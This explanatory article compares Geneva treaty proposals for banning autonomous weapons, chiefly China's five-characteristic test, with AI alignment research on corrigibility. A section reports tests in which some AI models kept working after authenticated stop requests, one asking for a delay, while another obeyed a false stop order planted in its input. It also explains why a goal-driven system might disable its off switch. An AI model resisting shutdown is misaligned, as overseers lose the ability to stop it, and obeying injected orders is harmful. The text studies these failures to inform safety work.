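# Prohibited Weapon Autonomy and AI Shutdown: Do the Diplomatic and Technical Definitions Match?

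## What is being negotiated in Geneva, and what is corrigibility?

Autonomous weapon systems are weapons that, once activated, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Governments have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss which of these weapons to ban and how to restrict the rest. Some of the criteria they have proposed concern control after launch, specifically whether anyone can still stop the weapon and whether it can learn to behave in ways nobody expected. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, have similar concerns. They have long worked on how to build a capable system that lets people switch it off or correct it, a property they call corrigibility. The diplomats and the researchers use similar language, but it is unclear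 whether they have the same danger in mind.

### Autonomous weapons and the law they must meet

A close-in weapon system is a fast-firing gun that protects a warship from missiles. Once the crew switches it on, its sensors search for anything that matches a "target profile", such as the speed and radar signature of an incoming missile, and the gun fires when they find a match. An operator watches and can call off the firing, but nobody chooses the particular missile. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), lists these guns among several existing autonomous weapons, along with mines, which are set off by the victim's presence or contact. An autonomous weapon therefore need not contain AI. A drone that only steers itself does not qualify, and neither does software that only advises a human on what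 to strike.

Governments disagree about a great deal in this field, but the core of the definition of an autonomous weapon is fairly stable. Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by AWS* that most versions are based on the capacity to select and engage targets without human intervention. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words. As a result of this capacity, the person who activates the weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where, which troubles lawyers.

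International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to these weapons, and three of its rules recur throughout the Geneva talks. The rule of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule of precautions in attack requires commanders to do everything feasible to spare civilians, including cancelling or suspending an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be disproportionate.

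All of this requires judgement about a particular place and moment, and the user of an autonomous weapon has to make that judgement early, when activating it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle contributes to military action only while the army uses it that way. A commander who launches a weapon with such vehicles in its target profile must be satisfied beforehand that every similar vehicle the weapon could meet, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, will be in military use. Circumstances can change after activation, and the law addresses stopping a weapon through the duty to call off an attack.

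### The convention and the consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980. The convention is mostly a framework, and the bans and limits are in attached protocols, such as those on mines and booby traps or on incendiary weapons. A 1995 protocol prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently. The ICRC counts it among the most successful cases of disarmament because states agreed on it before any army had fielded the weapon. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want another protocol of this kind.

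The parties to the CCW took up the subject in 2013. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Any party to the convention can take part, as can other states, international organisations and non-governmental organisations. Since 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, has kept a working draft, the "rolling text", and revised it as the delegations argued. The group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the contents without deciding whether the result would be legally binding. In November 2026 the convention's Seventh Review Conference gave the group two more years and put off the choice between a binding protocol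 and a non-binding framework, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Each of the 128 parties has a veto in practice, because decisions are made by consensus. The GGE's mandate, reprinted in the report of its 2025 meeting (United Nations, 2025), was to "conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus". The convention as a whole follows the same rule by custom. A United Nations document from the preparations for the Second Review Conference records the parties' statement that they had always proceeded by consensus and had never taken a decision by vote. At the Sixth Review Conference, a few countries held up progress on both autonomous and incendiary weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021).

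Delegations can also use the veto on questions that have nothing to do with weapons. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how, in November 2024, Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the parties' annual meeting only if the others accepted restrictions on observers, so the delegates met informally. For anyone reading the resulting text, the veto's effect on drafting is probably more important. A clause survives only if no delegation objects strongly enough to block it, which favours wording that governments with different aims can each read in their own way.

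Negotiations can start without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can send the UN Secretary-General a written proposal for a new protocol. If a majority of the parties, 65 or more, agree, a negotiating conference follows, and it is open to every state. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots urged governments to keep this option open. It is less certain whether such a conference could adopt a protocol without consensus. Article 8 does not contain the word "consensus", as Disarmament Insight (2011) noted, but it provides that states adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and a government opposed to a protocol could argue that this requires consensus.

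### Two tiers

Many of the proposals take what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which prohibits some autonomous weapons outright and regulates the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a treaty of this kind in 2023, according to *What are LAWS?*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). He wanted states to ban, by 2026, systems that function without human control or oversight and that nobody can use in compliance with IHL. The GGE's draft also combines prohibitions with regulations. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a September statement to the group, calls this structure a valuable framework.

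Landmines offer a precedent. States first restricted them in a 1980 CCW protocol, which they tightened in 1996 with requirements such as fencing and monitoring, and with limits on how long a mine may stay live. In 1997 a large majority of states decided that these restrictions were not enough for mines that a person sets off, and banned those mines in a separate treaty. Anti-vehicle mines remained lawful, subject to restrictions, so the type of target determined which of the two tiers a mine fell into.

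Governments have not agreed on which autonomous weapons to ban. A broad criterion could cover weapons that navies have relied on for decades, while a narrow one might cover nothing that any army owns or plans to buy. China, for instance, would prohibit only weapons that have five characteristics, one of which is that nobody can terminate the weapon once it is running.

### Why researchers worry about the off switch

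The alignment researchers' concern starts from a simple argument, which Omohundro (2016) illustrates with chess in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. A machine that is off plays no chess, so a machine whose goal is to play good chess has a reason to keep itself on. An essay in Scientific American makes the same point with a robot whose only instruction is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it delivers the coffee nine times out of ten. If it first disables the switch, it delivers nearly every time. The instruction gives it no reason not to, so a system that simply picks the action with the best chance of success will disable the switch. The argument doesn't assume a survival instinct or ill will, and it applies equally to other tasks, such as bookkeeping.

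*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that an agent with almost any goal has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can achieve more of the goal if it keeps running. It is easy to program a simple machine to stop at the press of a button. The problem the paper describes arises only when a system, unlike a landmine, has enough autonomy and general intelligence to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking its operators out of pressing it, or building a second system that has no button.

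The strength of this argument is disputed. Omohundro himself allowed for odd exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, raises a more serious difficulty. A real agent may have many goals, possibly including respect for what people want. Staying on might serve one goal and damage another, so predicting that the agent will probably try to stay on requires further assumptions about what its goals are and how much weight each carries. Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even on the way to an existential catastrophe, and the argument falls well short of establishing that claim. It still gives reasonable support to the more modest claim that a system built to finish tasks, and that gives no weight to being interruptible, has a reason to avoid interruption.

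Corrigibility would remove the worry. Informally, a corrigible system accepts, and does not undermine, its operators' attempts to correct, modify or stop it. Soares and colleagues expected such a system to tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off, and not to manipulate or deceive its programmers. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the system should tend to repair it, or at least report the fault, and any new system it builds should be corrigible too. Stopping on command is only part of corrigibility. Researchers often study that part separately as the shutdown problem, which is how to design a capable, goal-directed agent that does useful work and neither prevents nor causes its own shutdown. Causing shutdown is a concern because an agent that valued shutdown too highly might do harm to provoke it. No design that Soares and colleagues examined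 in their mathematical model met all their conditions.

### Three meanings of "it can be stopped"

A diplomat and an alignment researcher could both ask for a machine that people can stop but mean different things. They might want a means of termination, which is a working channel or mechanism for stopping the system. They might want compliance with termination, which is the system's disposition to stop when told to and to leave that mechanism intact. Or they might want people to have the capacity to intervene in time, which means being able to notice a problem, decide and act before the harm is done.

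A robot lawnmower with a remote stop button shows how the three differ. Suppose the mower is rolling slowly towards a flower bed and its owner notices with half a minute to spare. The owner presses the button, but the transmitter is dead. The owner acted in time, and the mower's program would have halted the blades on receiving the signal, so only the means of termination has failed. An armed drone is in the same position when the enemy has jammed its only radio link, and an ordinary landmine has no such link at all.

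In a second case, the transmitter works, but the mower's makers have tuned its software to maximise the area of grass cut. The signal arrives with plenty of time left, and the mower fails to comply because the software finishes the lawn before responding. A switch that cuts the power directly would solve the problem for a lawnmower, which cannot tamper with the switch, but would not be enough for a system that can. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) draws a similar distinction between the shutdown mechanism and the system's compliance. It takes the case in which a safe shutdown procedure is already designed and ready, and counts a system as corrigible if it does not work against its operators when they use that procedure.

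AI agents have already failed to comply with requests to stop in software tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models by inserting such requests into recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks and giving the models a way to check the operator's digital signature. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of cases on two standard sets of tasks, and in 1.4% of cases on recorded sessions with real developers. The highest overall rate for any one model on any of the three sets was 11.7%, for the open model Qwen 3.8 27B. No model complied every time. Some carried on after the check confirmed that the request was genuine; in one case, Kimi K3 verified the signature and then asked for a delay because its finished work was still "unsubmitted". Because the rates are low and a model's explanations do not establish why it acted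 as it did, the experiment is better evidence that compliance can fail than that self-preservation is the cause.

Biyani and colleagues also found the opposite fault. When they hid a false stop order in the data the models were reading, with no signature check available, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 cases. A weapon that stopped on anyone's order would be of little use against an enemy who could send one, so compliance has to mean obeying only authorized people.

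In the last kind of failure, the mower has a good transmitter and a program that halts the blades at once, and the owner is willing to press the button but sees a hedgehog in the long grass a second too late. Better software or a second button would not help, but a slower mower might, or a rule against mowing at dusk. The problem is acute for weapons, because some can select and engage targets faster than a person can react. The ICRC argues that the rule of precautions may require a commander to choose another weapon or method if it would leave people time to step in and reduce the harm to civilians, and if using it is feasible in the circumstances.

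## Which weapons does China call unacceptable?

China proposes that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. It set out this version of the two-tier approach in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), a three-page submission to the GGE. The paper lists five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon: lethality, autonomy, "impossibility for termination", indiscriminate killing and "evolution". The ban could cover a fair number of weapons or almost none, depending on how one reads each characteristic and whether a weapon must have all five.

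### The five characteristics

Lethality means "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means". Almost any armed system meets this condition, and China seems to include it mainly to limit the scope of the talks. Elsewhere in the paper, China argues that the CCW does not aim to prohibit all conventional weapons and that the experts should concentrate on platforms with a lethal payload, which would exclude a reconnaissance drone, however autonomous it is.

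China defines autonomy as the "absence of human intervention and control" throughout "the entire process of executing a task". This test is harder to meet than the one in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which covers only the steps from identifying a target to engaging it. China divides an attack into observation, orientation, decision and action, and a weapon might not count as autonomous if a person takes part in even one of these steps. The definition must exclude the launch, because someone always gives a weapon its task and switches it on, and no weapon would be autonomous if that counted as intervention.

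Impossibility for termination means that "once started, there is no way to terminate the operation". China does not specify who must be able to stop the weapon, or how quickly. It is also unclear whether a drone meets this definition if it has a working radio link at launch but loses it to enemy jamming an hour later. China is classifying types of weapon, so the definition probably applies to the drone's design and excludes it, even though its operators can no longer recall it. Whether the definition applies to the design or to the drone's current state, it concerns the means of termination and leaves open how to treat a machine that receives the order to stop and does not comply.

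Indiscriminate killing means the device kills and maims "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". Taken literally, this definition is very hard to meet. A commander bound by the rule of distinction could not use a weapon that often mistook farmers for soldiers, but that weapon would still be choosing among targets. A weapon could fall outside the category if its target profile excluded anything at all.

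Evolution means that the device learns autonomously by interacting with its environment and can "expand its functions and capabilities in a degree exceeding human expectations". China does not say whose expectations count, and a weapon's designer may expect things that its user does not. China evidently knew this part was unfinished, because it encouraged "more specific evaluation criteria on autonomy and evolution".

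### From a definition to a prohibited category

China's earlier *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (2016) contained no list of unacceptable characteristics. China wanted a binding protocol and a strict definition of the human role, and it dismissed "meaningful human control", a phrase many campaigners favour, as too vague. Its objections applied to autonomous weapons in general. It doubted that they could distinguish soldiers from civilians, said they could not make proportionate decisions, and warned that they would make it hard to hold anyone accountable.

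China listed the five characteristics in a position paper in April 2018, when many delegations were suggesting attributes that might characterise these weapons. One much shorter suggestion, recorded in UNODA's summary of the discussions, was a system with neither human control after activation nor "subordination to the chain of command". *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) quotes China's list, and the wording is nearly the same as in 2022. The 2018 version refers to having no way to terminate "the device" and to "indiscriminate effect", which became "the operation" and "indiscriminate killing" in the 2022 version.

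China changed how it used the list more than it changed the wording. In 2018 it used the five characteristics to define lethal autonomous weapons, so a weapon that lacked even one was not an autonomous weapon and fell outside the negotiations. In 2022 it used the same five to define only the weapons that states should prohibit. A weapon that lacked one could still be an autonomous weapon, and states could still regulate it. China had therefore accepted a wider scope for the talks while leaving the scope of the proposed ban about the same.

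On 13 April 2018 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) welcomed what it described as China's first expression of a desire to negotiate a protocol against the use of fully autonomous weapons. According to the campaign's report on the meeting, when campaigners asked for details, the delegation replied that it supported a ban on use but not on development or production. A country could comply with that ban and still stockpile the weapons. The 2022 paper proposes a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", citing the protocol on blinding lasers as a model, but does not specify whether the prohibition would extend to making them.

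### All five, or any of them?

In paragraph 11 of the 2022 paper, China writes that the characteristics of unacceptable weapons "should include but not limited to" the five, but in paragraph 12 it proposes a ban on weapons "with all of the five characteristics".

The basic characteristics of a category are usually the ones that all its members share. If the basic characteristics of a bird include, but are not limited to, feathers and a beak, then an animal needs both to be a bird and may need something else as well. On this reading of paragraph 11, a sixth characteristic would make the unacceptable category smaller, because a weapon would need all six to belong to it. The phrase would widen the ban if any one characteristic, listed or not, were enough to make a weapon unacceptable.

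Paragraph 12 also leaves a little room for a broader ban. It says that weapons with all five "clearly" pose significant humanitarian risks and that states could work towards prohibiting them, but it does not say that a weapon with four is harmless. A delegate could therefore argue that having all five is sufficient for prohibition and that China never called it necessary.

That argument probably doesn't reflect what China meant. The only ban in the paper covers weapons with all five characteristics, and the list began as a definition that required every item. Gerald Mako, a Cambridge researcher, also reads the characteristics as cumulative in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), and calls the resulting line "remarkably narrow". The rest of this section uses the cumulative reading.

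### Weapons that fall in neither category

The weapons China calls acceptable can have a high degree of autonomy but "are always under human control". Under paragraph 13, this means that people can use them in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way, can suspend them at any time, and can rely on them to comply with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. As with the unacceptable category, a weapon must meet every condition on a long list to qualify, so it can easily fall outside both categories.

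A fire-and-forget missile needs no guidance from its crew after launch. Many such missiles fly to a target the crew has already picked, so they are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense. A hypothetical missile could instead fly to an area behind the front, search for tanks with its own sensor and attack the first tank it recognises. It would ignore buses and ambulances, its software would never change, and it would have no radio receiver.

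The missile is lethal, and after launch nobody intervenes or can call it back. But it discriminates between targets and does not learn, so it has only three of the five characteristics a weapon must have for China to call it unacceptable. It is not acceptable either, because people would have to be able to suspend it at any time, and they can't. China has proposed to prohibit unacceptable weapons and regulate acceptable ones, so its proposal would neither prohibit nor regulate this missile.

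Even if one considers only whether people can stop the weapon, a gap remains between "no way to terminate" and "can be suspended at any time." A drone might accept an abort signal until the last ten seconds of its dive, or only while it stays within radio range. It lacks the characteristic that China would prohibit, because there is some way to terminate its operation, but at times nobody can suspend it.

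China could close the gap by treating every weapon outside the unacceptable category as acceptable. Mako reads the scheme in roughly this way, saying that a weapon that lacks at least one of the five characteristics may incorporate autonomy as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement. Paragraph 13 would then describe how states should regulate the weapons they keep. If binding, those rules would be surprisingly strict. An army would have to give the tank-hunting missile, and every other autonomous weapon that flies out of contact, a receiver or stop using it.

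Paragraph 14 makes that outcome unlikely, because it lets countries decide on "their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" in light of their national situation. A government could decide that a short flight time or a small search area is enough control. The scheme firmly prohibits very few weapons and sets demanding conditions for the others, but each country would apply those conditions to itself.

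### Four weapons and five characteristics

The table applies the cumulative test to four weapons. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it with a warhead. The one in the table has a fixed target profile, and an operator can abort its attack over a communications link. The air-defence gun resembles the close-in weapons on warships and has a crew that watches and can switch it off. The naval mine floats freely and explodes on contact with a hull. The last weapon is a hypothetical swarm of small armed drones that nobody can recall. The drones attack anyone they find, share what they learn during the attack, and develop tactics that their makers did not foresee.

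| Weapon | Lethality | Autonomy | Impossibility for termination | Indiscriminate killing | Evolution | Prohibited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition with an abort link | Yes | Doubtful, because an operator can intervene | No | No | No | No |
| Automatic air-defence gun | Yes | Doubtful, because a crew supervises it | No | No | No | No |
| Drifting naval mine | Yes | Yes, on the wording of the definition | Yes | Yes | No | No |
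| Learning swarm with no recall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two results are unsurprising. Few governments want to prohibit a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and an operator who can abort an attack has at least some control over it. China also asks the GGE to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, and defensive weapons from offensive ones. These distinctions would be further reasons not to prohibit the gun.

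A sea mine is hard to place because it has four of the five characteristics and escapes the ban only because it cannot learn. It will sink a warship, a ferry or a fishing boat, and once it is adrift nobody can stop it. It may also be too simple to count as autonomous, and China may class it as automatic. It would then escape for two reasons, both because it is a crude device, but its crudeness does not make it less dangerous to the people on the ferry.

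Only the swarm meets the whole test, and its makers could change that with a small modification. If they fitted each drone with a receiver and chose a code that grounds the entire swarm, there would be a way to terminate the operation. The swarm would then have at most four of the characteristics, and the ban would no longer apply. It would still attack anyone it finds and still learn in ways that nobody foresaw. The definition does not require anyone to watch the swarm, send the code, or be able to intervene in time. Kania noticed this weakness in 2018, pointing out that a system with a failsafe for shutting it down after a malfunction would not meet China's definition.

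The makers could also avoid China's definition by freezing the software before launch, so that the swarm no longer learns, or by programming the swarm to spare some class of target. But the stop command is probably the easiest option, and most armies would want one anyway.

A rule that encouraged armies to fit stop commands would help, because a swarm is safer if people can ground it. But the command would not make the swarm lawful to use, because the rule of distinction would still forbid attacks on whoever happened to be there. The modified swarm would also fail to meet China's conditions for an acceptable weapon, and it would fall into the same gap as the tank-hunting missile, although the swarm is far more dangerous.

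### Is the definition too narrow?

Critics charge that China has offered to ban a weapon that nobody would build. One reader put this bluntly in a comment under *China's position on autonomous weapons*, an online post about a 2023 article in the Chinese Journal of International Politics. The reader expected the law to miss everything that anyone would have tried to make, "short of prepotent superintelligence". In the article, *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) are more restrained. They find "many shades of grey" in China's approach and write, in a passage the post reproduces, that the definition "sets an extremely high threshold" for regulation.

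Qiao-Franco and Bode also interviewed Chinese delegates to the GGE, who did not consider the definition narrow. According to the extract in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the delegates thought that rapid technological progress could soon lead to weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, as states did with blinding lasers.

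The delegates' argument covers only part of the definition. A weapon with no human oversight has autonomy in China's sense, and it might also be impossible to terminate, but lack of oversight does not by itself make it kill regardless of target. An advanced military that removed people from the process would presumably trust the machine to find the right targets, and it would have good reason to keep the machine's behaviour within what its commanders expected. Even if the delegates are right that fully autonomous weapons are coming, their definition may not cover them.

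IHL already forbids attacks that do not distinguish between military targets and civilians. Every weapon that meets China's test kills without making this distinction, so its use would be unlawful even without a new protocol. The ban on use alone that China supported in 2018 would therefore mostly restate existing law for a small group of weapons. A ban on developing or producing them would add to existing law, but China has not clearly said that it wants one.

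Kania suspected that China proposed the ban to keep its own military options open. A ban on such extreme weapons could be symbolic, and it would implicitly legitimise even fully autonomous weapons that lacked one of the characteristics. It might also put pressure on the United States and other democracies, whose publics are more sensitive to the issue. On the day China's diplomats called for a ban, its air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms.

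Kania also compared the diplomats' definition with one in a 2011 dictionary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The dictionary describes an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Because such a weapon distinguishes its targets, it cannot also kill regardless of target, so the diplomats' ban could not cover it.

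Later observers have reached similar conclusions. Mako writes that the cumulative threshold excludes many capabilities China is developing, and calls China's stance "undeniably comfortable". *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls the position strategically ambiguous and notes that it has not stopped the PLA from trying to automate nearly everything it does.

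Some of the same evidence supports a more generous view. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, because its command culture is highly centralised and it hesitates to give even human officers much independence. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, surveyed Chinese official, military and academic writing and found that human control under Communist Party leadership was one of its main principles. They also found deliberate ambiguity, which they interpret as a way to balance international cooperation with national security, but they found real debate about ethics too.

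These accounts are compatible. China's leaders may sincerely dislike the idea of a weapon nobody can stop, and they would also give up very little by banning such weapons. Their motive is hard to establish from outside, and it matters less than the wording, because a protocol with this definition would be equally narrow either way.

### What China said in 2025 and 2026

China has not published a revised list. Mako found that China's threshold stayed the same in its contributions to the GGE through 2025, and found no new working papers or shifts in rhetoric in the group's consultations by early 2026. Chinese specialists also still use the categories. A glossary from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, cites the 2022 paper when it explains that acceptable weapons must comply with distinction, proportionality and precaution.

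In its public statements, however, China has tended to speak of human control in general. In October 2024 its delegation told the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, that weapon systems "should remain under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. A year later the delegation supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", but wanted states to agree first on how to characterise the weapons and what to regulate, according to the ministry's *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025). This condition gives China a reason to delay for as long as the definition is in dispute, and China's own definition is part of that dispute. In November 2025, when 156 states in the First Committee backed a resolution urging progress towards an instrument, China abstained, while the United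 States and Russia voted against it, according to Mako.

Later that month China submitted another *Working paper* (2025) to the parties to the CCW. It welcomed further talks in the GGE, with a view to "substantive progress as soon as possible", and called for a balance between military security needs and humanitarian concerns. It neither repeated nor withdrew the five characteristics. China cited two position papers as examples of its earlier proposals, one on regulating military AI and one on the ethics of AI, but not the 2022 working paper. This omission is only weak evidence that the five characteristics have become less important to China, because the two papers were only examples.

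China's language became somewhat stronger in the autumn of 2026. On 23 September its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that states should ensure that humans always have the final power to decide (Xinhua, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026). Fu also opposed using such weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians. On 8 October Sun Xiaobo, head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, told the First Committee that relevant weapons systems "must remain under human control" (China Daily, *China urges stronger arms control cooperation*, 2026). Sun listed human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation as four principles. "Differentiated regulation" may well refer to the two categories, since the 2022 paper had already called for "tiered and categorized regulation".

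If China applied these statements literally, they would rule out many more weapons than its proposed ban. A weapon that selects and attacks a target by itself leaves the final decision to a human only in the weak sense that somebody decided to launch it. If every weapon must remain under human control as paragraph 13 describes it, both the tank-hunting missile and the drifting mine would fail. But Fu and Sun were stating principles in general debates, and neither report records them proposing to prohibit weapons that don't meet those principles.

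Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, lists China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to have one at the Review Conference in November. The United States told the conference that Presidents Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that same week. China's most detailed account of what a protocol should prohibit is still the one it gave in 2022.

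## Where do other governments and the Red Cross draw the line?

China's five characteristics describe the machine, while most of the rival tests concern how much control its users have and how well they can foresee what it will do. *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Anand and Puscas, 2023), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, compares ten proposals, including China's. Under all ten, nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL. Governments disagree about whether this requires new law and whether to ban anything else.

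### Weapons outside human control

In September 2021, France and Germany proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that operate outside a responsible human chain of command and control. In July 2022, they joined Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a paper that proposed outlawing weapons operating "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command". The seven states would regulate other autonomous weapons under the two-tier approach.

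This ban would cover very few weapons because of the word "completely". A commander who chooses the search area, target profile and launch time has some control over a weapon, even if nobody can communicate with it after launch. The ban would probably also not cover the tank-hunting missile with no radio receiver, which fell between China's two categories. The chain of command does not change this, because it determines who is responsible for a weapon, and an officer can be responsible for a weapon that nobody can recall, as artillery officers are for every shell they fire.

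Other European states, including Austria, Ireland and Switzerland, backed a stricter test. Their April 2022 joint paper, shared by 23 delegations in all, described weapons that select and engage targets without any human control as unlawful. Under this wording, human control over the launch might not be enough, because people would also need some control over the choice of target. Anand and Puscas contrast this with the Franco-German outline, which lets the machine make some of the calculations between identifying a target and engaging it.

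France and Germany mentioned stopping the weapon only in a list of measures that each state could adopt for itself. The list includes communication links and the ability to deactivate the system when necessary, "unless technically not feasible". This exception could cover many of the weapons at issue. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a torpedo that hunts by itself may have no practical way to receive an order. An army could also argue that a link is not feasible for a drone flying through heavy jamming.

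The same list calls for human approval of any substantial change to mission parameters, which is the nearest the outline comes to a rule on learning. This would stop a weapon from giving itself a new task or a larger search area, but it could still learn new ways to carry out its existing task. France still wanted a limit of this kind in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate listed limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters among the subjects missing from the GGE's final report.

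By late 2025 most of these governments had moved to a more flexible phrase. In a working paper published by the United Nations (2025), 42 parties to the CCW, including France and Germany, said they were ready to negotiate and noted "growing convergence" around "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Of the seven states behind the 2022 paper, only the Netherlands, whose ambassador chaired the GGE, did not sign. Under the new phrase, a small amount of control is no longer automatically enough, but each army can argue about what is appropriate in its own context.

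### The Red Cross's two bans

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended banning two kinds of autonomous weapons: those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, how long and over what area the weapons operate, and the situations in which armies use them. It also wants people to supervise these weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

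The ban on unpredictable weapons does not mention learning, but it would probably cover many weapons that learn. If a drone changes its criteria for a target during an attack, the commander who launched it can hardly predict what it will strike an hour later. The ban would probably not cover a drone that learned only to save fuel, because the ICRC is concerned with a weapon's effects on its surroundings. A change in the software matters only if it makes those effects harder to foresee.

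The ban on targeting people depends on what the weapon attacks, so the ICRC would prohibit a drone whose target profile described human beings even if the drone were entirely predictable and had a good abort link and an attentive operator. The ICRC objects on ethical grounds to a machine deciding who lives and who dies. It also has a practical concern, because the law protects soldiers who have surrendered or are badly wounded, and they can look much like soldiers who are still fighting.

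This line resembles the one between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, and it has the same problem. A weapon that targets tanks would count as a weapon against objects, even though it kills the crews inside. Still, an engineer can check whether a target profile describes a person or a tank much more easily than a diplomat can settle how much human control is enough.

*UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (Keaten, 2026) reports that the UN and the ICRC renewed their joint call for bans and restrictions in August 2026, warning that "the risks have intensified". On 28 August, a week before the GGE finished its work, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on the elements it considers critical for a binding instrument. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, after the Review Conference, urges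 states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### A broad treaty

Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Nigeria, Panama, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Uruguay submitted a complete draft treaty in July 2022, intended as Protocol VI to the CCW. It would ban autonomous weapons that cannot distinguish between civilians, active combatants and combatants who are out of the fight. It would also ban weapons whose autonomous functions are meant for attacks outside "meaningful human control". Parties would meet every year and report on their compliance.

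"Meaningful" broadens the ban in Protocol VI, while "completely" narrows the one in the seven-state paper. The seven-state ban would not cover a weapon whose operator has one second to approve each of forty targets, because the operator has some control over it. The sponsors of Protocol VI could reply that such control is not meaningful. But "meaningful" is vague, as China had objected, and a government that joined the protocol might keep using the same weapons by interpreting the term generously.

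Chile and Mexico proposed a text that relies less on that word. It would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons that humans cannot control, and of weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The wording of the second prohibition is almost exactly the ICRC's. Chile and Mexico also gave the clearest reason for wanting new law. The existing rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions were written when a person made the value judgement at the moment of using force. They argue that those rules still apply but are insufficient once a machine acts at that moment.

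Pakistan, which called for a ban as early as 2013, signed the 42-party paper in 2025, as did Chile, Mexico and several sponsors of Protocol VI. By September 2026 a record number of states supported negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But supporting negotiations does not mean supporting Protocol VI, and the 42 parties ranged from governments that wanted a wide ban to France and Germany, which had proposed a narrow one.

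### Is existing law enough?

The United States thinks IHL already marks the limit. In March 2022 it joined Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom in submitting a set of principles and good practices. The six restated that the law prohibits weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot otherwise be used lawfully. They added that states should not develop an autonomous weapon that could not comply with IHL "under any circumstances".

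That is an easy standard for a new design to meet. A weapon that attacks every large vehicle it detects would be disastrous in a city, but an army might use it lawfully against an armoured column in an empty desert. The American approach would allow the weapon and hold the commander responsible for using it in the wrong place. The ICRC's approach would at least require limits on where the army could send it.

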